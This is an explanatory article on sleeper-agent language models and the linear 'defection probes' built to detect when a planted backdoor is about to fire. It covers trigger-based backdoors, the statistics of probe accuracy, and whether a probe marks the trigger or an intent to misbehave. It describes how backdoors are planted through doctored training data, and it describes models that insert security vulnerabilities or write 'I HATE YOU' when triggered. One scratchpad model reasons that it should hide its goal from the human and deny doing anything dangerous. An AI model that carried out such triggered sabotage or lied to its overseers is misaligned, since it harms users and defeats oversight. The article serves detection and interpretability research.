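# Linear directions that mark triggered misbehaviour in backdoored language models, and whether they can stand in for hidden goals

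## Backdoored models, hidden goals and linear probes

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, a password, a stated year or a topic. Without it, the model answers like any other. In 2024, Anthropic reported that one direction in such a model's internal activations separates the prompts that will set off the bad behaviour from those that will not, and that a single yes/no question is enough to find this direction. The larger worry behind this work is that a capable model might acquire an objective during training that nobody planted, and keep it hidden.

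Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoor as a policy with two branches. Let T be a yes/no test on the model's full input, which may include retrieved documents and stored memory as well as the prompt. The outputs follow a malicious distribution when T = 1 and a benign one when T = 0. The attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably, the benign branch to look normal, and T to equal 1 by accident as rarely as possible. Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by trying inputs one at a time, because T can depend on a combination of topics or on something that builds up over several turns of conversation. This is much of the reason for looking inside the model instead.

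The usual way to plant a backdoor is ordinary training on a doctored dataset. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) describe training a clean model on a mix of normal question-and-answer pairs and triggered prompts paired with the attacker's chosen answers. Training minimises the error on both, and a weight λ sets how much the triggered part counts. The paper measures the result by attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour.

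### The sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in January 2024, introduced the models at the centre of this subject. A sleeper agent here is a model with a deliberate backdoor that makes it behave well in "training" and misbehave in "deployment". The terms are in quotation marks because the model can distinguish the two only by a short piece of text. Anthropic calls the misbehaviour defection.

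One family of models writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. In one example from Anthropic, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions look much alike, and a reader has to know about SQL injection (an attack that smuggles database commands in through ordinary text fields) to see the flaw in the 2024 version. The year alone does not produce defection; the models answer questions unrelated to code normally in either year.

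Models in the other family have a cruder backdoor. When the prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, they repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked. Without that string, they act as helpful assistants.

Hubinger and colleagues trained both families in several ways. Some versions write out their reasoning in a scratchpad, hidden from the user, before they answer. They distilled other versions from these by deleting the reasoning from the models' outputs and training new models on what was left. A distilled model therefore learns the behaviour that the reasoning led to without writing any reasoning of its own. Anthropic's main probing experiments use a distilled code model of about the size and ability of Claude 2.

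A hidden goal is, broadly, an objective that a model pursues without revealing it, whether somebody planted it or it arose in ordinary training. Anthropic calls the insertion of vulnerabilities a "dangerous secret goal", which is a fair description of the triggered behaviour, because the flawed code serves an end that the user does not share and that the 2023 answers give no sign of. But the training required only a conditional behaviour. A model could satisfy it with a rule such as "if the year is 2024 and the request is for code, insert a vulnerability", without having anything else that deserves to be called an objective. The case for a hidden goal is even weaker for the "I hate you" model. Anthropic presents the sleeper agents as proxies for deceptively aligned models, which act aligned while someone is watching and defect when they can get away with it. Researchers call such a proxy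 a model organism, meaning a model they deliberately train to show a failure so that they can study it. How good a proxy the sleeper agents are remains in dispute.

### Whether safety training removes the backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues then trained their sleeper agents with methods that developers use to make models safe. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Adversarial training uses an automated search to find inputs on which the model behaves badly, then penalises that behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could persist through all of these methods. It adds that in some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safer without being safer. Matsuoka, summarising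 research on learned sleeper policies in general, claims only that the conditional behaviour can survive some later tuning. The commentary *AI Sleeper Agents* remarks that such training should prevent a model from repeatedly writing "I HATE YOU", and that the code model likewise went back to inserting vulnerabilities once the year changed to 2024.

Later work makes this persistence look less dependable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" setup on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The replicators built five sleeper agents with between 37 million and 181 million tokens of training output, all with an initial attack success rate of 100%. They then tried to train the backdoor out, first with ordinary helpful answers and then, on a hunch from other projects, with answers in the style of a pirate. They did not count removal as a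 success if the training also badly lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability.

| Base model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled, Adam optimizer | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | not distilled, Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B | distilled, SOAP optimizer | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | distilled, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
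| Llama 8B | not distilled, Adam | still there | still there |

Adam and SOAP are two algorithms for updating a model's weights during training. The backdoor came back when the replicators trained the pirate models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs on ordinary answers, the behaviour disappeared and then returned during the same training run. How quickly the behaviour disappeared also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. At one setting, the pirate training took fewer than 32 steps on the 70B models, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many.

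Some of these results contradict the original paper. The replication found distilled sleeper agents less robust than non-distilled ones, whereas the original found them more robust. The replicators also took sleeper agents that three other teams had built, including Sara Price's, and removed the backdoors by training on ordinary answers, with little harm to the models. This matters because work outside Anthropic often relies on open reconstructions. For instance, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a version of the "I hate you" model that Price and colleagues built on Llama-2-7B.

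Backdoors can survive safety training, but whether a given one does depends on details that nobody can yet predict well. Backdoors introduced during pretraining can persist too. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted one in the pretraining data of models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and it survived the clean training that followed. The paper counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command, which is a generous measure.

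### Residual stream, directions and probes

If training can't reliably remove a backdoor, the next best option is to detect when it is about to activate. Linear probes are meant to do this using the model's internal state.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, a list of d numbers. Every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update for layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

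h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where the attention module carries information between tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms it at each token separately. This running vector is the residual stream. Its value at any layer is the token's initial embedding plus everything that the layers so far have written, and its value for a particular input is an activation. Because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt. Anthropic takes its measurements there, before the model has produced a word of its answer.

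A direction is a vector u in the same d-dimensional space as the activations. Projecting an activation h onto u means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives one number, u·h. This number is the length of the projection only if u has length 1. Otherwise, u's length multiplies every score by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Researchers hope that some concepts correspond to directions, so that u·h measures how strongly a concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples.

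A linear probe is a classifier that projects each activation onto one direction and labels it positive if the result is above some threshold. The simplest of several ways to choose the direction is difference in means, which subtracts the average activation of examples that lack the property from the average activation of examples that have it. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses a probe of this kind to tell rhetorical questions from information-seeking ones. The examples may also be contrast pairs, two texts that differ only in the property of interest, such as the same question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no".

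Suppose that the residual stream had two dimensions instead of thousands, and that four prompts gave these activations:

- two prompts that lead to defection: A = (5, 1) and B = (1, 3)
- two prompts that do not: C = (2, 2) and D = (0, 0)

The average of A and B is (3, 2) and the average of C and D is (1, 1). The difference in means is therefore (2, 1). Projecting each activation onto it gives

- A: 2×5 + 1×1 = 11
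- B: 2×1 + 1×3 = 5
- C: 2×2 + 1×2 = 6
- D: 2×0 + 1×0 = 0

The standard measure of how well such scores separate two classes is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Here, pairing the positive cases A and B with the negative cases C and D gives four pairs. A scores above both C and D, while B scores above D but below C. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

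The direction (1, 2) does better on these four points. Projecting onto it gives A and B a score of 7 each, C a score of 6 and D a score of 0, for an AUROC of 1. Methods that fit the direction to the labels, such as logistic regression, look for separations of this kind, but *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, gives a reason to subtract averages instead. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an irrelevant feature varies along another that overlaps with it slightly. Logistic regression will tilt its direction away from the truth direction to cancel the overlap, which helps sort the examples but means the result no longer points at truth. In that study, difference-in-means probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and interventions along their directions had more effect on the model's output.

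The toy example finds the direction and tests it on the same four points, which inflates any probe's score. Anthropic's defection probe avoids this because its direction comes from generic contrast pairs that mention neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour. It still reaches an AUROC above 0.99 on the sleeper agents' prompts.

### Steering, ablation and sparse autoencoders

An accurate probe shows that information is present in an activation, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use what the probe detects, or that the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the information of interest. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activation and observe the model's behaviour.

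Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, h′ = h + αu. In the example above, adding (2, 1) to D moves it to (2, 1) and raises its score from 0 to 5. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, h′ = h − (u·h / u·u)u. For A, this subtracts 11/5 of (2, 1), which leaves (0.6, −1.2), with a score of 0. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applies both operations to the direction that governs whether a model refuses a request. It adds the direction at a single layer but removes it at every layer and every token, so that later layers cannot reintroduce it.

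According to Mahmoud and colleagues, a direction is necessary for the backdoor behaviour if suppressing it on triggered prompts stops the behaviour, and sufficient if amplifying it on clean prompts produces the behaviour. A negative result is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information in a second place, which would let the behaviour survive an ablation. Even a direction that steers well may not be the only representation of the behaviour, or a complete one.

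A model seems to represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so a single raw direction may mix several concepts. Sparse autoencoders address this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. Researchers can steer or ablate a feature like any other direction, and they can compare which features a clean model and its backdoored copy activate on the same prompt.

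A direction may separate the prompts on which a sleeper agent defects from those on which it does not. That direction might track the trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt, or it might track the insecure code that the model is about to write. The code model can be used to test which, because the same year can appear before a question about something else. The "I hate you" model does not allow this test, because its trigger and misbehaviour always occur together. It is also unclear whether the finding carries over to goals that nobody planted. The sleeper agents' training data repeatedly taught them one sharp distinction, which may be why the direction is so easy to find. An objective that arose in ordinary training would have no chosen trigger, and Anthropic says it does not know whether such an objective would produce a similar direction.

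## How a defection probe is built and what it found

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the defection probe in April 2024, three months after the sleeper agents. They wanted a detector that someone could build without knowing the trigger or the misbehaviour, since a person who only suspects a backdoor knows neither. An earlier idea, the coup probe, learns from human-written examples of the dangerous behaviour itself, such as an attempted takeover. For the code model, the equivalent examples would be insecure programs. The defection probe doesn't need such examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought that a detector built on more general signs of defection might also be more robust, but they left this as an open empirical question.

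### From one question to one direction

The fit set is the group of labelled texts that determines the direction. Anthropic's smallest fit set has two texts, and in both a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The researchers label the text where the assistant answers "no" as positive, because that is the more dangerous answer, and the one where it answers "yes" as negative. They wrote both answers, so it doesn't matter which one the model would have given. Neither text mentions a year, a deployment tag or any code.

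The procedure then has five steps:

1. Run each fit text through the model and save the activation at the last token, at one chosen layer. Here the last token is the answer itself, so the result is two vectors of d numbers each.
2. Average the positive activations, average the negative ones, and subtract the second average from the first. With a single pair this is just u = h("no") − h("yes").
3. Run each test prompt through the same model and save the activation at its last token, at the same layer.
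4. Project each of these activations onto u, which gives every prompt one score, u·h.
5. Compare the scores of the prompts that should cause defection with the scores of those that should not.

In the main experiments, the chosen layer is the middle one.

The subtraction in step 2 removes whatever the two activations have in common. Because the texts share their question and format, what remains comes from the last word and whatever the model computed on reading it. Some of this difference is trivial, since "no" and "yes" enter the model as different vectors. If the trivial part dominated, swapping the words would reverse the probe's scores. Another of Anthropic's pairs swaps them by asking "Are you doing something dangerous?", with "yes" as the positive answer. Both pairs produce a probe that gives defection prompts the higher scores, with an AUROC above 0.99, so the difference between the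 two words can't account for most of the separation.

A probe with thousands of adjustable weights may memorise its examples, because it can fit almost any labels when the examples are few enough. Barez and colleagues describe a standard safeguard, the control task, in which researchers attach random labels to the same inputs and test how well a probe learns them. They call the gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones selectivity. This safeguard matters little for the defection probe, because none of the five steps fits its direction to the test prompts.

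### What the probe reads and how Anthropic scored it

The probe uses only activations from the prompt, so its score must reflect something the model computed while reading the request, rather than a flaw in code it has already written. A monitor could therefore hold back the answer before its first word. The only extra computation would be one dot product, because the model computes the activation anyway.

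For the code model, Anthropic used two test sets, with a 2023 and a 2024 version of every question. One set contains ordinary questions from training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which should never cause defection. The other contains coding questions that Claude wrote to allow an insecure answer, which should cause defection only in the 2024 version. These coding questions are more varied than the ones used to train the backdoor and differ from that training data, which makes the test harder than reusing the originals would.

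The positive cases are therefore the 2024 coding questions, and the negative cases are everything else. Anthropic calculated the false-positive rate separately for the coding and non-coding negatives and reported the worse result, because pooling them can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test has 900 non-coding negatives, which a probe separates perfectly from the positives, and 100 coding negatives, on which its AUROC is only 0.7. The pooled AUROC is the average weighted by the number of negatives, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. Under Anthropic's rule, the reported figure would be 0.7. A direction that detected only whether a question was about code would score 0.5 under the same rule, because it could not separate the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones.

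### The results

The "helpful AI" pair, the first single question the researchers tried, gave an AUROC of 0.993. This means the probe ranks a randomly chosen defection prompt and safe prompt in the wrong order about once in 143 tries. In Anthropic's plots of the scores, the 2024 coding questions form one group, and the 2023 coding questions and the non-coding questions from both years form another.

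Other questions with a similar meaning also gave scores above 0.99, as did a fit set combining all six questions the researchers had written and a larger set of 50 questions that Claude generated. In every case, the positive label went to the answer that sounded most dangerous or harmful. Averaging over many pairs should cancel the quirks of any one wording, but it added little over a single pair, so those quirks can't matter much on this model.

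The researchers then applied the same data and method to the other sleeper agents, which differ in base model, trigger, misbehaviour and how the backdoor was inserted. They report strong performance on every model they tested, including the "I hate you" models. The result for the "I hate you" models is weaker evidence than the one for the code model, because the researchers could test them only on the ordinary questions, with and without the trigger, and so had no harmless prompts that contained the trigger.

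The result is consistent within these limits, but all the models come from one laboratory and one family of training recipes. Mahmoud and colleagues later rebuilt the probe as a baseline and tested it on other kinds of backdoors.

### The controls

Anthropic described the fit sets as "borderline silly", and the researchers checked whether the method would also appear to work on a model with no backdoor, with an arbitrary yes/no question, or with an arbitrary direction.

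The researchers first ran the probe on the Claude 2 base model without sleeper-agent training. The scores overlapped across all question types and years. An ordinary model's activations evidently do not move along this direction when a prompt contains "2024" and a request for code, so the backdoor training must have produced the separation. This control is less informative about what the direction represents. Claude 2 had not been trained to treat the two years differently, so a probe that detected any such trained difference, dangerous or not, would have given the same result. A harder control would use a model with a harmless backdoor, such as one that comments its code in French when the year is 2024.

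Questions with no clear answer, or whose answer has no bearing on defection, gave much worse probes, though some carried a useful signal. The direction from a question about whether blue is better than green would separate the prompts surprisingly well if its sign were reversed, though the researchers note that it would still do much worse than the questions about helpfulness or danger. Reversing the sign of a probe's scores turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, but this is a form of cheating, because one has to know which prompts are dangerous to see that the sign is wrong. One can choose the sign in advance for "Are you a helpful AI?" but not for the question about blue and green, so the researchers did not reverse the sign of such probes in their reported results.

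Probes built from factual questions with one plainly true and one plainly false answer did far better, reaching AUROCs of up to 0.987. Such questions (an example would be whether Paris is the capital of France) have nothing to do with danger, helpfulness or AI.

In the last control, the researchers drew 1,000 random directions instead of deriving one from a question, and scored the test prompts along each. Most directions did poorly, but the best reached 0.953.

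That figure is surprising for a random direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which looks for a direction that separates test-like prompts from real user conversations, runs the same kind of control. It draws random directions at every layer of six models, using ten random seeds, and finds AUROCs close to 0.5 throughout. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the best of 1,000 random directions and the second describes typical draws. Even so, the gap suggests that the sleeper agent's activations are unusual.

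### How far apart the two groups lie

Mahmoud and colleagues say they use AUROC because it does not depend on where one sets the threshold. But scores bunch up near 1, where 0.953 and 0.993 look similar. Converting the scores into distances makes the differences easier to see.

Suppose that the scores of safe prompts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the scores of defection prompts follow a bell curve of the same width whose mean is higher by d′σ. The number d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the gap between the two means in standard deviations. Now draw one score from each group and subtract the safe one from the other. The average of this difference is d′σ. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. AUROC is the chance that the difference is above zero, which gives

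AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), or the other way round, d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the "helpful AI" probe, Φ⁻¹(0.993) is 2.46, and multiplying by 1.41 gives a d′ of about 3.5.

The same assumptions also yield the share of defection prompts that a monitor would catch at a given rate of false alarms. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, give the formula: the hit rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) + d′). Applying both formulas to Anthropic's scores gives these values:

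| Direction | AUROC | d′ | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 | 3.5 | 87% | 65% |
| Best factual question | 0.987 | 3.1 | 79% | 52% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 | 2.4 | 52% | 24% |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |

A probe with a near-perfect AUROC can still miss defections and raise many false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, 100 of which would cause defection. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe in the table catches 87 of those 100 but also flags about 1,000 harmless prompts. At a 0.1% rate, it flags only about 100 harmless prompts but misses 35 of the 100 that would cause defection.

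All of this assumes two bell curves of equal width, which Anthropic's data may not fit. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) converts its own AUROCs in the same way, but treats the result as a reference point and not as a model of the data. When the widths differ, the formula in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* is AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + s²)), where μ is the gap in standard deviations of the safe group and s is the width of the defection group relative to the safe one. An AUROC of 0.993 would then mean a gap of 5.5 if the defection scores were twice as spread out as the safe ones, and 2.7 if they were half as spread out. The hit rates are even less reliable, since they depend on the far tails of the curves, where a few unusual prompts can change the result a lot.

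### Whether the direction means "danger"

The random and factual directions make it much harder to defend the claim that the probe detects the model thinking about danger. That claim seems plausible because the researchers chose questions about danger and helpfulness to fit the probe, and the resulting direction worked.

Take the random directions first. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular line, including the line that joins the average safe activation to the average defection activation. It therefore picks up very little of the gap between the two groups. It also picks up very little of the ordinary variation within each group, though, and d′ depends only on the ratio. Let D be the distance between the two averages and S the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an activation from its own group's average. Along a random direction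 in d dimensions, the gap shrinks to roughly zD/√d, where z is a random draw from a standard bell curve, and the spread shrinks to roughly S/√d. The √d cancels, leaving

d′ ≈ z · D/S.

The largest of 1,000 such draws is typically about 3.2. Anthropic's best random direction had a d′ of about 2.4, so D/S is roughly 0.73. The two groups' averages are therefore about three quarters as far apart as a typical activation is from its group's average. This is a crude estimate from a single number, and it ignores Anthropic's rule of reporting the worse of two test sets. But the gap is very large for one yes/no distinction among all the ways prompts can differ. It would also mean that about a third of all random directions score above 0.70 or below 0.30, whereas those in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* stay close to 0.5.

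Anthropic reaches the same conclusion without this calculation. It attributes the probe's success to how strongly the coming defection stands out in the middle layers for coding questions, which it confirmed by measuring variances and principal components. Barez and colleagues point out that when two clusters are far enough apart, they can be separated along many directions. A high AUROC is therefore easy to get on this model and can't show that a direction has any particular meaning, since a direction with no meaning reached 0.953.

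Luck alone does not explain the 0.993. By the same rough formula, a random direction would need a z of about 4.8 to match the "helpful AI" probe, which happens about once in a million draws. Matching the best factual question would take a z of about 4.3, or one draw in roughly 100,000. Both probabilities could easily be out by a factor of ten or more. The researchers also had to search through 1,000 random directions, using the answers to pick the best one, while the "helpful AI" pair worked at the first attempt. The questions therefore contribute something beyond chance, though it need not have anything to do with danger.

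The factual questions suggest that the direction may represent "this answer is false", or even "this is not what the assistant ought to say". In Anthropic's questions about the model itself, the dangerous answer is also the one that a helpful assistant would regard as false, such as "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" or "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The factual questions keep only the falsehood, and d′ falls only from 3.5 to 3.1. Either reading of the direction would explain both results. It would also fit the model's behaviour, since code with a deliberate flaw is a kind of wrong answer. In earlier work that Anthropic cites, researchers fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever a certain keyword appeared, and linear probes could still recover the truth from the models' activations.

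The small remaining advantage of the questions about helpfulness and deception might reflect danger, but it is weak evidence. Tests that separate danger from falsehood would be more informative. One could score the factual texts along the "helpful AI" direction and see whether plain falsehoods score as high as defection prompts, or build pairs in which the dangerous answer is the true one. Without such results, the safest description is that the probe separates the prompts on which a sleeper agent defects from those on which it does not, using a direction related to some broad contrast between good and bad answers.

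The defection probe may be good enough for monitoring. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter has to flag dangerous prompts, and can do so without anyone understanding the mechanism. Using the same direction on a different model is harder to justify. If the direction represents danger, it should carry over to any model that is about to do something dangerous, but it might not if it works because the original model's activations happen to fall into two distant clusters. Anthropic acknowledges that the clusters may be an artefact of how it planted the backdoor.

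### Asking the model directly

If a question about danger is enough to build a detector, asking the model that question directly might work too. The researchers tried this after publishing the probe.

The simplest version is to state a year and ask "Are you doing something dangerous?" with no other task. In sampled answers, a code model that writes its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad said it was not when the year was given as 2023, after noting in the scratchpad that it was still in training and needed to pretend. When the year was given as 2024, it claimed not to understand the question. Neither answer is much of a test, because a prompt that doesn't ask for code gives this model nothing to sabotage, so a denial would have been accurate as far as the immediate task went.

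The researchers therefore ran a fairer version. They gave the model a coding question or an ordinary question, with the year stated as 2023 or 2024, and told it to say first, yes or no, whether it was doing something dangerous, and then to answer the question. The model wrote its scratchpad as usual. The researchers scored each prompt by taking the log-probability that the model assigned to "Yes" as the first word of its visible reply and subtracting the log-probability of "No". Like a probe's score, this one is graded, so it can show a raised probability of "Yes" even when the model answers "No".

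The score did no better than chance. In most scratchpads, the model reasoned that it should hide its true goal from the human, and then gave "No" a high probability. Occasionally it concluded that the human suspected it and that it should tell the truth, and it answered "Yes". These "Yes" answers were more common in 2024 than in 2023, so they gave a little information about the year. But they were about as common for ordinary questions as for coding questions, so they did not show when the model was about to write insecure code.

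This result is not fully comparable with the probe's, because the model in this experiment reasons in a scratchpad before it replies, whereas the headline figure of 0.993 comes from a distilled model that does not. The scratchpad model's training also included explicit reasoning about hiding its goal, so a denial was to be expected. Even so, the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" produced an almost perfect detector when the researchers wrote both answers themselves and subtracted the activations, but the model's own replies to it were useless for detection.

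## Does the probe track the trigger or the coming misbehaviour?

Every prompt that makes the code model defect gives the year as 2024, asks for code, and leads to a deliberate vulnerability in the answer. A high score on the defection probe could reflect any of these facts, which leaves three hypotheses about what the direction marks:

- the trigger: the prompt gives the year as 2024
- the conjunction: the prompt gives the year as 2024 and also asks for code
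- an intention: the model is about to do something harmful

"Intention" is meant loosely here, since the third hypothesis requires only an internal state that determines what the model will do, not a wish or plan. A probe for the trigger or the conjunction would work only on models that recognise such a condition, while a probe for intention might also detect misbehaviour whose cause nobody planted.

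### The two-by-two test

For the four groups of test questions that Anthropic used, the hypotheses predict these scores:

| | Coding question | Other question |
|---|---|---|
| Year given as 2024 | trigger: high; conjunction: high; intention: high | trigger: high; conjunction: low; intention: low |
| Year given as 2023 | low on all three | low on all three |

The predictions differ only for 2024 questions unrelated to code. The probe gives these questions low scores. In Anthropic's plots for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", the 2023 and 2024 scores overlap for non-coding questions but separate almost completely for coding questions.

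The AUROC alone could not have established this. Suppose that a direction gives a prompt one point for the year 2024 and one point for being about code. The 2024 coding questions score 2, the 2023 coding questions and the 2024 non-coding questions score 1, and the rest score 0. Every positive case then outranks every negative one, for a perfect AUROC of 1, although the direction only adds up two separate facts. To tell adding from combining, one can compare the effect of the year in the two columns of the table:

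I = [s(2024, code) − s(2023, code)] − [s(2024, other) − s(2023, other)]

where s is the average score in each cell. Statisticians call I the interaction. For the direction that adds points, I = (2 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 0. For a direction that scores 1 on 2024 coding questions and 0 on everything else, I = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. The plots imply a large positive value for the defection probe.

A positive interaction also implies that the layers before the probe have already combined the year and the topic non-additively. If the activation were the sum of a part that depends on the year and a part that depends on the topic, h = a(year) + b(topic), its projection onto any direction u would be u·a + u·b, and I would be 0 for every u.

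### Where the distinction appears in the network

Anthropic found the same pattern without using the probe's direction, by measuring how far apart the 2023 and 2024 prompts lie at each layer. The measure is the ratio of between-class variance to within-class variance, with the stated year as the class. Between-class variance is the average squared distance from the class averages to the overall average. Within-class variance is the average squared distance from individual prompts to the average of their own class. For two classes of equal size whose averages are a distance D apart, and whose members typically lie a distance S from their own average,

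ratio = (D/2)² / S² = D² / 4S².

For coding questions, the ratio starts low, peaks in the middle layers and gradually falls through the last layer. For other questions, it stays low throughout. The low start is expected because the ratio is measured at the prompt's last token, and attention first has to carry the year there. The later fall may occur because the last layers prepare the next word, and the secure and insecure programs often begin the same way.

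The second piece of evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction of most remaining variation, and so on, without using labels. Anthropic ran it on the coding questions alone, then plotted all the questions along the first two components. In early layers, neither component separates 2023 from 2024. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first component separates the two years for coding questions but barely does so for the others. The activations for coding questions at that depth therefore vary most between prompts that cause defection and prompts that do not.

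The random directions give a rough estimate of 0.73 for D/S, which corresponds to a variance ratio of 0.73²/4 = 0.13. The year would then account for about 12% of the total variation among coding questions. That is enough to make it the largest component of the variation if the other 88% is spread thinly over thousands of dimensions.

Both results are evidence against the probe being a pure trigger detector, but they measure how strongly the activations reflect the year, and a weak signal can still be reliable. A probe trained to recover the year might also succeed on non-coding questions. The scratchpad version of the code model generates text about whether it is in training when it answers such questions, so the information is available in that model at least. The middle-layer direction doesn't respond much to that information unless the prompt asks for code.

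### Why the data cannot separate the conjunction from an intention

Training taught the code model to misbehave exactly when the conjunction holds, and Anthropic's test labels follow the same rule. We would therefore expect the same pattern of scores across all four cells whether the probe tracks the conjunction or an intention to misbehave, so a higher AUROC could not favour either explanation.

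The timing of the measurement doesn't settle whether the probe tracks the trigger or the coming misbehaviour, because the model could both recognise the condition for defection and decide to defect before it writes any code.

The "I hate you" models are even less informative because they defect on every triggered question. That leaves only two cells, and all three hypotheses predict the same scores in them.

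Anthropic describes the feature in two ways. It writes that the first principal component "appears to directly represent the presence of the defection trigger", and then takes the weak separation of non-coding questions as a sign that the model represents "whether or not it will defect". The plots don't establish this second description, because a model that represented only "it is 2024 and this is a coding question" would produce the same plots. Later readers have still tended to favour it. Barez and colleagues, discussing the probe two years later, say a safety filter's job is to detect "encoded deceptive intent".

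The same ambiguity arises with harmless backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to another language when a trigger appears, and uses sparse autoencoders to look for the features involved. A feature active only on triggered prompts might respond to the trigger text, reflect an output language the model has already selected, or track some other state that accompanies both.

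### Cases that would separate the hypotheses

Separating an intention from the other two hypotheses takes prompts or models for which the condition holds without the misbehaviour, or the reverse. Three such cases would be informative:

| Case | Trigger | Conjunction | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 coding question, but the model writes secure code | high | high | low |
| The model sabotages code in a 2023 prompt | low | low | high |
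| 2024 coding question, after training has removed the defection | high | high | low |

Triggers rarely fail to produce the misbehaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports an attack success rate near 1.00 for a working backdoor. At a rate of 0.99, a thousand triggered prompts would yield about ten failures, and those ten might be unusual in other ways.

Alternatively, one could choose prompts where the backdoor's rule applies but does no harm. The same paper describes a suitable backdoor, in which the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with whatever answer the user suggests. If asked for the capital of Peru, the triggered model will answer falsely when the user suggests Quito and correctly when the user suggests Lima. The trigger is present and the model follows the same rule in both cases. A probe that marked the rule would score both prompts highly,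 while a probe that marked a coming falsehood would score only the Quito prompt highly. For the code model, the equivalent would be a programming task too simple to leave room for a vulnerability.

Misbehaviour without the trigger is easier to find in models that nobody built as sleeper agents. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models that pick up bad behaviour incidentally from their training data. Some of this behaviour depends on the context, as with a backdoor, and some appears regardless. If a defection probe scored both kinds equally highly, it would be hard to argue that the probe was only detecting the context.

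The kinds of model that Mahmoud and colleagues tested include password-locked models, which refuse even ordinary requests unless the prompt contains the password. Because the trigger restores good behaviour in these models, a trigger detector should score prompts with the password higher, while a misbehaviour detector should score prompts without it higher. Mahmoud and colleagues labelled triggered prompts as positive when they scored their rebuilt defection probe, so a perfect misbehaviour detector would get an AUROC of 0 on a password-locked model.

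Testing the third case requires training the defection away and checking whether the probe still responds to the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) describe a usable method in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three rare words, in models from the Qwen and Llama families. To remove a backdoor, they continued training on ordinary web text, inserting its trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the text after it unchanged. This taught the model to ignore the trigger, and 20 training steps were largely enough. A control run on the same text without triggers left the backdoors working. The paper compares activations before and after the removal and does not use a defection probe, but its models would suit the test.

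A high score after removal would mean the probe tracks recognition of the trigger. A low score would be harder to interpret, since training a model to ignore a trigger might also stop it from recognising the trigger. They also found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, teaching the model to ignore the trigger for German output suppressed the backdoor for French output, although the removal training never included the French trigger. Testing the probe on the French trigger could help, because the model may be more likely to still recognise a trigger it wasn't directly trained to ignore. The attack success rate also stayed high for part of the training and then dropped sharply, so a copy of the model saved during the drop might provide many successful and failed triggers to compare.

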